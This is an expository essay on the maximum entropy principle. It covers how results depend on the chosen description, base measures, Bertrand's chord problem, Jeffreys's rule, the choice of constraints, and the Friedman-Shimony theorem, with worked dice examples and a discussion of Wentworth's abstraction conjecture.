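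The side faces matter because ordinary maxent gives every outcome the same weight, so a face split into three cells starts with three times the weight of an undivided face. If face i has kᵢ cells, its probability is proportional to kᵢ exp(λi), and the counts act as a base measure that nobody chose on purpose. The effect does not depend on the figure of 55/14. For the die that averages 4.5, a six has probability .331 with the fourteen cells and .347 with the six faces. The two descriptions agree for every average only if the cell counts are equal or grow from face to face by a constant factor, which a different λ can cancel.

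Everyday descriptions cause the same trouble. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives an example in which we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only term, maxent gives 1/2. If we instead use separate terms for red, blue and green, seven of the eight combinations of true and false make the object colourful, so maxent gives 7/8.

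Their second example includes the information that half of all birds fly. If the terms are "bird" and "flies", maxent gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three possibilities (not a bird, a bird that doesn't fly, a flying bird), and the probability is 2/3.

### Sides and volumes

Continuous quantities have no cells to count, but the choice of scale creates a similar conflict. Suppose a cube's side x is at most one metre. If x is uniformly distributed, the chance that it is under half a metre is 1/2. If the volume x³ is uniformly distributed, the chance is 1/8, because a cube with a half-metre side has a volume of an eighth of a cubic metre. The side and the volume cannot both be uniform, because a uniform volume gives x the density 3x².

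Adding a constraint reduces the disagreement but doesn't end it. Suppose the expected side is 0.75 metres. The density 3x² already has that mean, so a person who started from volume changes nothing and still gives a probability of 1/8 that the side is under half a metre. A person who started from the side gets a density proportional to exp(3.59x) and a probability of 0.142. Those two probabilities are close, but the chance that the side is under ten centimetres is 1.2 per cent for the person who started from the side and 0.1 per cent for the other, a factor of twelve. Their estimates differ most in ratio for small cubes, where the expected value constrains the distribution least.

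### What relative entropy repairs

Relative entropy removes the conflict once people agree on a base measure. Take the die again and give each face a weight of 1/6. However many cells a face has, they must share its sixth between them, so each of the three cells for a roll of 3 gets 1/18. Write p(i) for the probability of face i, and p(j | i) for the probability of cell j given that face. The relative entropy over all fourteen cells then splits into two parts:

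D(cells) = D(faces) + Σ p(i) D(p(j | i) ‖ m(j | i))

The constraint concerns only the faces, so we can make the last term zero by keeping the base measure's proportions within each face. This leaves the six-face problem, and the fourteen-cell calculation now gives .111, .129 and so on. Seidenfeld proves this as a lemma. Grünwald gives a more general theorem, which covers any change of description that can still express the constraint, provided the weights in the two descriptions match. In his gambling game, the base measure is the set of odds. If a bookmaker replaces one ticket on a 3 with three narrower tickets and prices them consistently, the gambler faces the same game as before.

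For a gambler, then, the bookmaker determines the base measure. Anyone else has to choose the weights some other way, which is no easier than choosing the outcomes. Giving the faces weights of 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 has exactly the same effect as giving the fourteen cells equal weights. A researcher who puts a uniform prior on a network's parameters, rather than on the functions they compute, makes the same kind of choice.

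Wentworth's conjecture uses P[X_L], the distribution of the low-level state, as its base measure. Changing coordinates causes no problem as long as everyone converts the same distribution, although switching from the positions of two particles to their midpoint and separation changes what counts as a part of the system. But two learners who each started with a uniform distribution in their own coordinates would have different distributions P[X_L].

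### Choosing by symmetry

Requiring that the names of the outcomes make no difference can fix the base measure but not the set of outcomes, because six faces can be renamed as well as fourteen cells can. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026) finds that a set of consistency axioms leaves the base measure open, and that adding this requirement forces it to be uniform. The paper identifies the requirement with the principle of insufficient reason, or indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to prefer one.

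The shape of the die helps more. A cube can come to rest in 24 orientations, four for each top face, and some rotation of the cube takes any one of them to any other. A weighting that no rotation changes must therefore give all 24 the same weight, so the six faces get equal weight too. This argument doesn't work for the fourteen cells, because the single cell for a roll of 1 contains four orientations and no rotation can turn it into a cell that contains only one. This is a good reason to start from six equal faces, but it relies on knowledge about cubes, and equal weights could be wrong for a die with a lead weight inside.

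The symmetries are less obvious in Joseph Bertrand's chord problem, from 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if its angle to the tangent at one endpoint is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle.

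In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that the problem's wording determines the answer, because it specifies neither the size nor the position of the circle. He pictured long straws falling on a floor with a circle drawn on it. If the same rule must hold for a smaller circle with the same centre, the distance r from the centre to the chord must have density q·r^(q−1)/R^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is some positive number. The chance of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. This excludes the angle rule, which gives 1/3, because its density doesn't have this form. The rules that give 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2) are both still allowed. Requiring the same rule for a circle drawn slightly to one side leaves only q = 1.

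Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction. Jaynes attributed this result to the tossers' lack of skill, not to ignorance. Any other distribution of chords would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and a person who can barely hit a circle cannot control the straws well enough to produce such differences. This argument is convincing for unskilled tossers.

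This result depends on making the chords by throwing straws, however. Drory's *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) shows that all three of Bertrand's answers are compatible with the same symmetries of rotation, scale and position, because what a symmetry requires depends on how the chords are produced. The straws fall without regard to the circle, so moving the circle changes which chords they make. If a person instead picks a point on the circle's edge and then a direction, the procedure moves with the circle, so requiring the answer to be the same wherever the circle is rules nothing out. The procedure therefore has to be known before the symmetries can give a distribution.

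Maximizing entropy does not solve the problem either. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom (2019) point out that Jaynes never calculates an entropy in his solution. They argue that maxent gives no unique answer for chords because the set of chords has no natural measure, and that relative entropy does not help someone who has no prior.

### Jeffreys's rule

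Harold Jeffreys proposed a way to avoid choosing between scales such as a cube's side and its volume. His rule makes the prior density of an unknown quantity proportional to the square root of its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change as the quantity changes. Applying the rule to the side gives the same prior as applying it to the volume, once both are converted to the same scale.

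Seidenfeld objected in 1979 that the resulting prior depends on the experiment, when it is supposed to express ignorance about the quantity. Let θ be the unknown chance that a loaded die shows a six. If we plan to toss it 12 times, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2). If we plan to toss until the third six, it gives θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2). Suppose we get three sixes in 12 tosses, with the last six on the twelfth toss, a result either plan could produce. The expected value of θ is then .269 under the first plan and .240 under the second, although the die, the tosses and our initial ignorance are the same. Someone who runs both experiments on one die would also have to decide which one to base the prior on.

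Other recommended priors have worse defects. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, show how to construct a Dutch book against a common "uninformative" prior for covariance matrices, which describe how several quantities vary together. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all.

Halpern and Koller prove that if a method gives the same answers under every legitimate change of description, then the only conclusions it can draw from non-probabilistic information are essentially those that follow by logic. It cannot even assume by default that two propositions are independent when nothing is known about either. Any rival to maxent that draws substantially more than the logical conclusions therefore also depends on the description. To object to a particular use of maxent, a critic has to show that a redescription that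 changes the answer is just as reasonable as the original. Halpern and Koller suggest requiring invariance only under suitable changes, so that "colourful" may become "red, blue or green" but "red" may not become "sparrow".

### Uses that don't depend on the description

Grünwald considers every base measure that seems possible and separates the questions that depend on the choice from those that don't. A few answers, such as the expected number of spots, follow from the constraints alone. For some other questions, all the base measures give the same answer, but that answer is a guess that could be wrong. Where the base measures disagree, Grünwald calls the use of maximum entropy ill-defined and advises against it. If we allow every base measure, they agree only on the answers that follow from the constraints.

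He partly solves this problem by giving equal weight to each possible value of the constrained function, without specifying how that weight is divided among the outcomes that produce the value. For the die, each number of spots gets equal weight, and the chance of a six is .234 whether a person distinguishes six outcomes or fourteen. The probability of a particular view of the side faces remains ill-defined, because the number of spots does not determine the view. In general, the method gives the same answer when the outcomes are redescribed for exactly those questions that the value of the constrained function settles.

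This makes good sense of the die, but the weights then depend heavily on what someone chose to report. If the reported average came from a score that treats a 5 and a 6 as the same, those two faces together would get only as much weight as a 1. The proposal also assumes finitely many outcomes. For the cube, "equal weight on each value" has no definite meaning until someone chooses whether the values are side lengths or volumes.

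### Leading digits

Wentworth considered a related worry about physical systems in 2023. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow until approximate knowledge of the initial state can predict only conserved quantities such as energy. He uses this to explain why Boltzmann distributions are so common. But "approximate" normally means knowing the leading digits of positions and velocities, and an alien or a very capable AI might describe the system in some other way and arrive at a different distribution.

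Wentworth replies that smooth dynamics make the leading digits special. For example, if x = 1.731417…, knowing that x begins 1.731 is enough to place x² between 2.996 and 3.000, and the later digits of x only refine the answer. But to get the later digits of x², we need the early digits of x as well as the later ones. Measuring instruments also favor leading digits. An engineer who wanted only the fifth binary digit of a temperature would probably build a thermometer that measured the first five and discard the other four. Observers therefore mostly see leading digits and mostly need to predict them. Wentworth accepts that some choices remain, such as how many digits to keep, but expects all such descriptions to lead to the same distribution if they respect the same smooth dynamics.

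Jeffrey Heninger gave a counterexample in the comments: an interferometer can measure the late digits of a length without the early ones. It splits a laser beam, sends the halves along different paths and recombines them. The brightness of the combined beam depends on the fraction of a wavelength left over in the path difference, not on the number of whole wavelengths. The gravitational-wave detector LIGO uses this to register changes of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres in arms several kilometres long.

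The example shows that smoothness alone doesn't decide which digits lead. Brightness is a smooth function of path length, yet the late digits of the length determine the leading digits of the brightness. Heninger remarked that if something is worth measuring, someone has probably found a way, so observers' aims matter as well as the dynamics. The example doesn't refute Wentworth, who claimed only that measurement favours leading digits in general, and few everyday quantities behave like the brightness of that beam.

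A separate gap in Wentworth's argument is that it doesn't establish whether observers should weight groups of similar cubes by side or by volume. It does explain why different observers would group similar cubes together, since the leading digits of a cube's side and of its volume carry much the same information.

In physics, the dynamics can also determine the base measure. The motion of an isolated system preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta, so a uniform weighting of that space stays uniform. Other smooth, chaotic systems produce other weightings. For example, if we start with almost any number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x), in the long run x spends about 20 per cent of the time below 0.1, twice the share under a uniform weighting. Chaos wipes out the starting point here, as Wentworth's account requires, but we have to study this particular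 rule to find the right base measure.

### Networks without a natural scale

A neural network provides much less basis for choosing the outcomes and the base measure. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words with arbitrary identification numbers, so the leading digits of those numbers mean nothing. Pixel brightness is a physical quantity, but most image files store something close to a power of the light's intensity, so weighting the stored values uniformly does not weight intensities uniformly.

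The choice is even less constrained for the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units compute. Many units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying everything that enters such a unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times as large without changing the function the network computes. A uniform weighting stays uniform after this change, but a coarse description is affected. For example, rounding activations to the nearest whole number could preserve the unit's variation in one version of the network and erase it in the other. Stretching some parts of an activation's range more than others changes the weighting too. One network might encode a cube's side and another its volume, with later layers in each making the necessary conversion. A uniform weighting over activations would then be uniform over side lengths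 in the first network and over volumes in the second.

Wentworth's point about smoothness still holds to some extent, because most networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in an activation has a small effect. But the change may have to be very small, since slight, carefully chosen changes to an image's pixels can change a classifier's answer. Some tasks even reverse the usual order of importance of digits. For example, a network that classifies numbers as odd or even needs only the last digit.

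A researcher could set the scale by measuring how much a change in the activations alters the network's output probabilities. This removes the arbitrary factor of ten and the difference between side and volume. But it is Jeffreys's rule again, with the activations as the unknown quantity and the network's output as the data, so Seidenfeld's objection applies. Attaching a second output layer trained for a different task would give the same activations a different base measure.

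## Choosing the constraints

Even when people agree on the outcomes and the base measure, maxent can use only the information in the constraints. Take a fair die and a second die that shows only 1 or 6, each half the time. Both average 3.5. If that average is the only constraint, maxent returns the uniform distribution for both. This is right for the fair die but badly wrong for the second, which never shows 2, 3, 4 or 5.

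Adding the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) as a constraint distinguishes these two dice. The fair die has a variance of about 2.92 and the other has 6.25, and the only distribution with a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 6.25 is an even split between 1 and 6. But a third die could show 1 and 6 with probability 2/9 each, 3 and 4 with probability 5/18 each, and never 2 or 5. It has the same mean and variance as a fair die, so maxent with both constraints returns the uniform distribution again. Five suitable constraints would determine all six probabilities, which would leave nothing to maximize.

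### Different summaries of the same data

A commenter in the online discussion *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* points out that the choice of summary is subjective. Someone with a record of die tosses could calculate the average, but could just as well count how many tosses came up 1 or 2. Suppose 100 tosses average 4.5, and 20 of them are 1s or 2s. Maxent then gives three different answers, depending on which facts become constraints:

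| Constraint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected spots equal 4.5 | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |
| 1 and 2 have a joint probability of .2 | .100 | .100 | .200 | .200 | .200 | .200 |
| Both | .069 | .131 | .061 | .115 | .217 | .407 |

With both constraints, a six is more probable than with either one alone. In the first row, the probability of a 1 or a 2 is only .133. Raising it to .2 would lower the mean, so the other tosses have to be higher on average to keep the mean at 4.5.

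Using every available statistic doesn't solve the problem because, as the same commenter warns, someone who measured thousands of statistics on a few hundred tosses would get a complicated distribution that fits chance patterns in the sample. Researchers can check which constraints improve predictions on new data, but that check is not part of maxent.

For continuous quantities, the choice of which summary to constrain determines the shape of the distribution. *The Common Patterns of Nature* (Frank, 2009) matches common distributions with the constraints that produce them. For a positive quantity, constraining the mean gives an exponential distribution, while constraining the geometric mean gives a power law, in which doubling the quantity always divides its frequency by the same factor.

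Suppose that everyone in a population has at least one unit of wealth, that the mean is 3 units and that the geometric mean is 1.95. If we constrain the mean, the chance that a random person has more than 20 units is about 1 in 13,000. If we constrain the geometric mean, it is about 1 in 89. Both summaries are accurate, and we cannot choose between them by comparing the entropies of the resulting distributions. Frank bases the choice on the process that generated the data. In his account, many small processes combine, most of their details cancel out, and the right constraint is whatever information remains.

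### From averages to expected values

A record of die tosses gives us data, such as an average of 4.5, while a constraint applies to the expected value of the distribution that a person assigns to the next toss. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (Uffink, 1996) examines the step from data to constraint. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average, but Uffink shows that other rules can lead maxent to very different probabilities. Justifying the answer to the die problem therefore requires a defence of the constraint rule as well as a reason for maximizing entropy.

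Jaynes's own presentation of the problem includes this step. He asked what maxent would give "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint" (quoted in van Enk 2014, *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*). Van Enk, like Uffink and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, sees no particular reason to interpret the data this way.

The LessWrong post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* applies the usual rule to a widget factory. Past sales averaged 25 red, 50 yellow and 5 green widgets a day, and the manager uses these averages as the expected values for today's orders. The manager starts by giving every number of orders from 0 to 99 the same probability. Maxent then makes zero the most probable number of green orders, with a chance of about 1 in 6. If the records showed between 4 and 6 green orders every day, the manager would be right to ignore this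 result.

Dimitrov (2012), in *The Art of Probability Assignment*, objects to this use of averages. Anyone with ten measurements of a quantity also knows how much they vary, so using only their average breaks the instruction to use all available information. Dimitrov would apply the rule only to single measurements, so that the distribution correctly predicts a result we already have. This is sensible for a quantity that barely varies, such as the energy of a litre of gas, but it does not work for a die. If a single toss lands on 6, the rule sets the expected value at 6, and the only distribution with that expected value gives 6 a probability of 1 on every later toss.

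Jaynes would accept a constraint from any source, even if it was "only the guess of an idiot" (quoted by Dimitrov). Maxent then derives what follows from an expected value, and whoever supplied the value is responsible for it. This position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that maxent takes us from data to probabilities.

Someone whose ten tosses average 4.5 could use several other rules. One is to require only that the expected value lie between 4 and 5. Entropy increases as the expected value moves towards 3.5, so maxent gives 4, and the chance of a six falls from .347 to .247. Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (a different work from the 2025 paper with that title), give the expected value a probability distribution that narrows as the sample grows. They then carry this uncertainty over to the probabilities of the outcomes.

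Van Enk keeps the expected value at 4.5 but applies the constraint to a person's beliefs about the die's six chances, starting from a uniform distribution over all possible sets of chances. This gives a six a probability of .380. The standard deviation for the chance of a six is .214, so van Enk sees little point in arguing over whether .380 or .347 is more reasonable.

We can also condition on the observed average instead of imposing it as a constraint. Uffink found that this doesn't give the uniform distribution even when the average is 3.5. Van Enk calculates that if every set of probabilities for the six faces starts out equally likely and the number of tosses goes to infinity, the resulting probabilities are .141 each for 1 and 6, .166 each for 2 and 5, and .193 each for 3 and 4. A die that strongly favours 1 or 6 seldom averages 3.5, so observing that average lowers the probabilities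 of those two faces the most.

*Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) argues that a general method must handle both expected values and direct observations. Physicists often have only expected values, while someone with a record of tosses has direct observations.

### Jaynes's defence of the usual rule

Uffink concludes that Jaynes's argument for the usual rule is unsatisfactory. Jaynes had compared the rule with maximum likelihood, the statistical method that picks the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. Suppose that the tosses are independent and each has the distribution m(x) exp(λf(x)) / Z(λ), with λ unknown. If n tosses give an average of f̄, the probability of the whole sequence is proportional to exp(nλf̄) / Z(λ)ⁿ. The logarithm of this expression is greatest when

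n f̄ − n · d log Z(λ)/dλ = 0

The derivative of log Z(λ) is the expected value of f, so maximum likelihood gives the λ at which this expected value equals the observed average of f. The constraint rule gives the same λ.

This calculation assumes that the tosses come from an exponential family built on f. Suppose they come instead from the die that shows only 1 or 6, and f is the number of spots. The calculation then selects the uniform distribution, because that is the best fit within the family. It shows how to choose λ once we have chosen f, but gives no reason for choosing f.

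Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, makes the same criticism and adds that Jaynes left out the prior for λ. Let π(λ) be the density of this prior. Maximizing the posterior probability of λ, instead of the likelihood, gives

expected value of f = f̄ + (1/n) · d log π(λ)/dλ

For example, suppose someone thinks a die is probably close to fair, and their prior for λ is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. After ten tosses that average 4.5, the λ with the highest posterior probability gives an expected value of about 4.03 and a 0.25 chance of a six. After 1,000 tosses with the same average, the expected value is about 4.49. The gap between the expected value and the observed average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the constraint rule is a good approximation for large samples, provided f is the right function.

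The correction is zero under a flat prior on λ but not under a flat prior on the expected value, because a prior that is flat in one is not flat in the other. In the same way, a flat prior on the side length of a cube is not flat in its volume.

### When do we know which function matters?

Caticha defends maxent but thinks that many of its failures come from confusing different kinds of constraint. All of them have the form "the expected value of f is F". He separates them by asking whether we know that f is relevant to the problem and whether we know F:

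| Case | Is f known to be relevant? | Is F known? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | The energy of a gas in equilibrium at a measured temperature |
| B | Yes | No | The energy of the same gas before anyone takes its temperature |
| C | No | Yes | The spots on a die with an expected value of 4.5, when nobody knows how the die was loaded |
| D | No | No | An arbitrary score for the faces of an unfamiliar die |

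Case B is the most common in physics. No one knows the exact expected energy of a gas, but Caticha argues that physicists do know energy is the relevant quantity, so they can leave its value open and still use only the information they have. Maxent then gives the family of Boltzmann distributions, and a thermometer reading picks out one member, which turns case B into case A.

Even in case A, the predictions are reliable only if the constraints include everything relevant to the question. Expected energy is enough to predict whether two gases will be in equilibrium, but not where to find a particular molecule. In case C, Caticha considers the maxent answer the best available but does not expect it to be accurate. The die problem belongs in case C unless someone can explain why the load should make each face more probable than the one below it by a constant factor.

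Caticha says we should ignore the constraint in case D, and he blames a well-known paradox about a three-sided die on treating case D as case B. A person who has only a list of numbers is also in case D. They can calculate the average of the numbers, their squares, their cubes or any other function of them, and have no reason to constrain one of these averages instead of another. Caticha thinks maxent gives no answer here. He makes an exception for questions about f itself, since the expected value of f must be relevant to them, though other constraints may be too.

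The main task is therefore to decide which function is relevant, and Caticha leaves this to be settled case by case. He mentions a test that Jaynes proposed. If a large-scale result is reproducible, any microscopic details that differed between the experiments must be irrelevant to it. This test helps exclude irrelevant details, but it does not identify the function to constrain. For example, an experimenter who controls the energy of a gas also controls the square of the energy. Constraining the expected square would make the probability of a state depend exponentially on E² instead of E, so the resulting distribution would not be a Boltzmann distribution. In the physical derivation, energy is the right choice because, unlike its square, it adds up across the parts of a system.

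People arguing about abstraction often overlook this problem. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* describes the constraints as our knowledge of a system, usually averages over its states, and justifies maxent as maximal ignorance about everything else. Wentworth's conjecture is closest to case B, because its multipliers can vary with the high-level variables. But the conjecture is only that a relevant list of functions exists; it doesn't identify the functions for any particular concept outside physics.

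### Fixing a value and fixing its expected value

The energy of an isolated gas stays exactly constant, but the Boltzmann distribution fixes only the expected energy. The same difference arises with two dice. If their total is exactly 9 and all the ways to get it are equally likely, the outcomes (3, 6), (4, 5), (5, 4) and (6, 3) each have a probability of 1/4, and neither die can show a 1 or a 2. If only the expected total is 9, the dice are independent under the maximum entropy distribution, each with an expected value of 4.5. Any pair of faces can then occur, and the total is 9 only about 16 per cent of the time.

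With more dice, the two constraints give increasingly similar results. For 1,000 dice with an expected total of 4,500, the standard deviation of the total is about 48, or 1 per cent of the expected total. For the energy of a litre of gas, the standard deviation is less than one part in 10¹¹ of the expected energy. Wentworth uses this to explain why physicists can exchange one constraint for the other. Distant regions of a gas are roughly independent once we know the temperature, so the total energy is the sum of a huge number of nearly independent terms and is rarely far from its expected value. Nearly all the probability therefore falls on states with almost exactly the expected energy, and states with the same energy are equally probable.

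Fixing the expected value is sometimes correct even in a small system. In a comment on Wentworth's post, dr_s pointed out that a system in contact with a heat bath exchanges energy with it, so the system's energy varies. An isolated system has no such exchange, and its energy should have a fixed value. The correct constraint depends on the physical situation, and the choice stops mattering only when the distribution has a sharp peak. Wentworth listed it as an open problem to determine when systems other than a gas have such a peak.

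Some systems have no such peak at the expected value. Shalizi's example in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* is the exponential family of random graphs, in which the probability of a network depends exponentially on features such as its number of links. These distributions often have two modes (values around which the probability is concentrated), and the expected value lies in the gap between them. Suppose a social network contains 30 per cent of all possible links. A distribution could match this figure as its expected value by producing networks with about 5 per cent of the links two thirds of the time and about 80 per cent the rest of the time, but it would almost never produce a network like the real one.

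Two modes can appear when the parts of a system reinforce one another, for instance when people tend to befriend their friends' friends. The links are then far from independent, so adding more of them doesn't necessarily concentrate the total around its expected value. Shalizi thinks the constraint rule seems more plausible than it should because people are used to distributions with a single sharp peak, where the expected value is close to the most probable one. His example shows that a distribution can match the averages and still be unrealistic, though it doesn't show that maxent must fail for every strongly connected system.

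The same distinction affects Wentworth's conjecture. If the low-level state determines a high-level variable exactly, as the motions of a gear's atoms determine its speed, then learning the speed rules out every state with a different speed. The conjectured formula with finite multipliers cannot rule out these states, because it gives a positive probability to every state that was possible before. For such variables, the formula is therefore at best an approximation, and a good one only if the distribution has a sharp peak around the right value.

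An exact value can still be written as an expected-value constraint. The widget post uses a function that equals 1 if there are at least 40 green orders and 0 otherwise, and sets its expected value to 1. The corresponding multiplier is infinite. For two dice that total exactly 9, the function would equal 1 when the total is 9 and 0 otherwise. This function isn't a sum of one term for each die, so the method keeps the maximum entropy form but loses the local terms that the conjecture requires.

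### Any distribution can have maximum entropy

As davidad's comment about Boltzmann distributions implies, every distribution that gives some probability to each outcome the base measure allows has maximum entropy under some constraint. To show this for a distribution p, use f(x) = log(p(x)/m(x)) as the constraint function. Its expected value under p is D(p‖m). For every distribution q with the same expected value of f,

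D(q‖m) = D(q‖p) + D(p‖m)

D(q‖p) is positive unless q = p, so p has the smallest relative entropy of all the distributions that meet the constraint. With a uniform base measure, this amounts to constraining log p.

Suppose a die shows 2 and 5 with probability .3 each and the other faces with probability .1 each. If p is this distribution, log p has only two values, so constraining its expected value just requires 2 and 5 to have a combined probability of .6. Maxent then returns the die's exact distribution, but we have learned nothing about the die, because we had to know its distribution to choose log p as the function to constrain.

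Shalizi adds that this method gives the desired distribution but usually the wrong family of distributions. In this example, varying λ changes how strongly the die favours 2 and 5, but it always favours them equally. Doubling λ gives each a probability of about .41. If the same workshop makes some dice that favour only 2 and others that favour only 5, no value of λ describes either kind.

A claim about a family can therefore be wrong in a way that a claim about a single distribution cannot. How much it rules out depends on how many functions the family may use. With one function and a free choice of base measure, any two dice that can show all six faces belong to the same exponential family. We can use the first distribution, p₁, as the base measure and log(p₂(x)/p₁(x)) as the function. A third die belongs to that family only if its probabilities are proportional to p₁(x)^(1−t) · p₂(x)^t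 for some number t. A fair die, a die that favours only 2 and a die that favours only 5 don't meet this condition, so they need at least two functions. With five functions, one family can contain every die that can show all six faces, so the claim again rules nothing out.

Wentworth's conjecture is equally empty if it allows one function for each value of the high-level variables, so measuring the distribution at only a few values is a weak test. Requiring each function to be a sum of local terms may not help much. If each low-level part still depends directly on the same parents once we know the high-level variables, the logarithm of P[X_L | X_H] / P[X_L] is automatically a sum of terms that each involve one part and its parents. Testing the conjecture therefore requires measuring the distribution at many values of the high-level variables and fitting all the results with far fewer functions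 than values.

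## Checking the result against Bayesian conditionalization

After settling the outcomes, the base measure and the constraints, a person can calculate a maxent distribution. If they then learn something more, and maxent and conditionalization give different updated distributions, they need to know which one to trust.

The two rules agree when the new information is that an event occurred. As in the widget example, a constraint can express this by giving the event a probability of 1. Let p be the distribution before the news and e the event. Any distribution q that meets the constraint puts all its probability inside e, and for every such q

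D(q‖p) = D(q‖p(· | e)) − log p(e)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the relative entropy is smallest when q is p(· | e), which is the answer conditionalization gives. The philosopher P. M. Williams pointed this out in 1980.

A similar calculation covers uncertain evidence. Suppose a person glimpses the die in bad light and now gives "even" a probability of .8. Minimizing relative entropy from a uniform prior gives each even face .8/3 and each odd face .2/3, so the proportions within each group stay the same. This update rule is Richard Jeffrey's generalization of conditionalization.

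In his 1986 paper, Seidenfeld first shows that if the starting distribution is uniform and every constraint, old or new, is that an event occurred, then imposing all the constraints together gives the same answer as conditionalizing on the events. His other results show that this agreement doesn't extend to constraints on expected values in general.

### An odd roll

Suppose a die has an expected value of 3.5, so that maxent gives each face a sixth, and someone then reports that the roll was odd. Conditionalization gives 1, 3 and 5 a third each. Maxent with both constraints in force gives something else:

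| Spots | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization | .333 | .333 | .333 |
| Maxent with "odd" and an expected value of 3.5 | .216 | .318 | .466 |

The distribution in the first row has a mean of 3. Without a 6, maxent can keep the mean at 3.5 only by giving the higher remaining faces more probability than the lower ones.

*Conditionalization as I-projection* (2006), a blog post by the philosopher David Corfield, discusses this example. The first row is the distribution closest to uniform that meets only the new constraint, and the second is the closest that meets both constraints. The mathematician John Baez commented that when two sensible procedures disagree, they usually answer different questions. Here, one person feels sure that a die is fair and hears about a single roll, while another doubts that the die is fair and learns that it averages 3.5 and never shows an even number.

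The confusion arises because "the expected value is 3.5" can describe either a die or somebody's belief about one roll. As a fact about the die, it stays true after the roll, but a person who learns that the roll was odd should lower their expected value for that roll to 3.

In Corfield's second example, a die averages 5.9 and the next roll is either a 1 or a 5. No single distribution meets both conditions, so maxent has no answer when given both as constraints. The two facts are still consistent, because the average describes the die and the other fact describes one roll. The natural procedure is to apply maxent to the average and then conditionalize on the roll being a 1 or a 5. With a mean of 5.9, maxent makes a 5 about 14,600 times as probable as a 1, so a 5 is almost certain after conditionalizing.

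This fits the division of labour Jaynes recommended between maxent and Bayes' theorem. But someone had to learn that the die averages 5.9. If maxent is also the right way to respond to learning this, its answers should behave like conditional probabilities.

### The Friedman-Shimony theorem

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed in 1971 that they do so only for a person with a very strange prior. The simplest case is a three-sided die marked 1, 2 and 3. With no other information, maxent gives each face a third. Let d_r be the statement that the expected number of spots is r, and suppose that maxent's answer after learning d_r is the probability conditional on d_r. For the middle face this means

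P(2 | d_r) = exp(2λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(2λ) + exp(3λ)) = 1 / (exp(−λ) + 1 + exp(λ))

where λ depends on r. The sum exp(−λ) + exp(λ) is 2 when λ = 0 and more than 2 otherwise. So P(2 | d_r) is 1/3 when r = 2 and less than 1/3 for every other r.

By the law of total probability, a person's current probability for an outcome must equal the average of the probabilities they would assign after each possible discovery, weighted by the probability of making that discovery. An average of numbers that never exceed 1/3 can equal 1/3 only if every number below 1/3 has zero weight. The person must therefore be certain, before anyone has tested the die, that its expected value is 2.

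Anyone less certain has to give up the starting value of a third. If the expected value is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, maxent gives a 2 a probability of .268 in either case, so the probability should already be .268 before the expected value is known. If the expected value is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, the probability should be .236. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, explained in Bayesian terms that a probability was too high to begin with if learning the expected value could lower it but never raise it.

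The 1971 proof works only if one of the values equals the average of them all, as 2 does here, so it doesn't cover an ordinary die, whose faces average 3.5. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this requirement with a short argument. Let g(y) be the average of exp(λy)/Z(λ) over the person's uncertainty about λ. If maxent's answers are conditional probabilities, g must equal 1/6 at y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. But each exponential with λ ≠ 0 curves upwards, so g does too unless λ is certain to be zero. A function that curves upwards everywhere can't take the same value at three points, so λ must be certain to be zero.

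The theorem therefore holds for three or more outcomes, if the function takes a different value on each. It doesn't apply to a coin, because the expected value fixes both probabilities without maxent. In the physical version, the outcomes are the energy states of a system. Since λ = 0 corresponds to an infinite temperature, a physicist who knew nothing else about the system would have to be certain that its temperature was infinite.

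### Is an expected value something one can learn?

The theorem drew several replies, mostly about the meaning of d_r. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, argued that "the expected value is 2" and "I have no reason to prefer one face" lead to the same distribution because they say the same thing. Friedman answered that only someone who already accepts maxent would think the two statements are equivalent. The first statement reports a finding about the die, while the second reports having none.

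D. Gage and David Hestenes offered a different defence, arguing that a uniform distribution has an expected value of 2, so a person who holds it can deduce that the expected value is 2. Friedman replied that 2 is only the person's current estimate. Being certain that it is correct would leave no room for evidence to change it.

Friedman also tried weakening d_r to say only that the expected value lies within some range. If the range includes 2, maxent still gives the uniform distribution. If it doesn't, maxent gives the same answer as an exact report of the endpoint nearest 2. The theorem then requires certainty that the range will include 2, which is no more reasonable.

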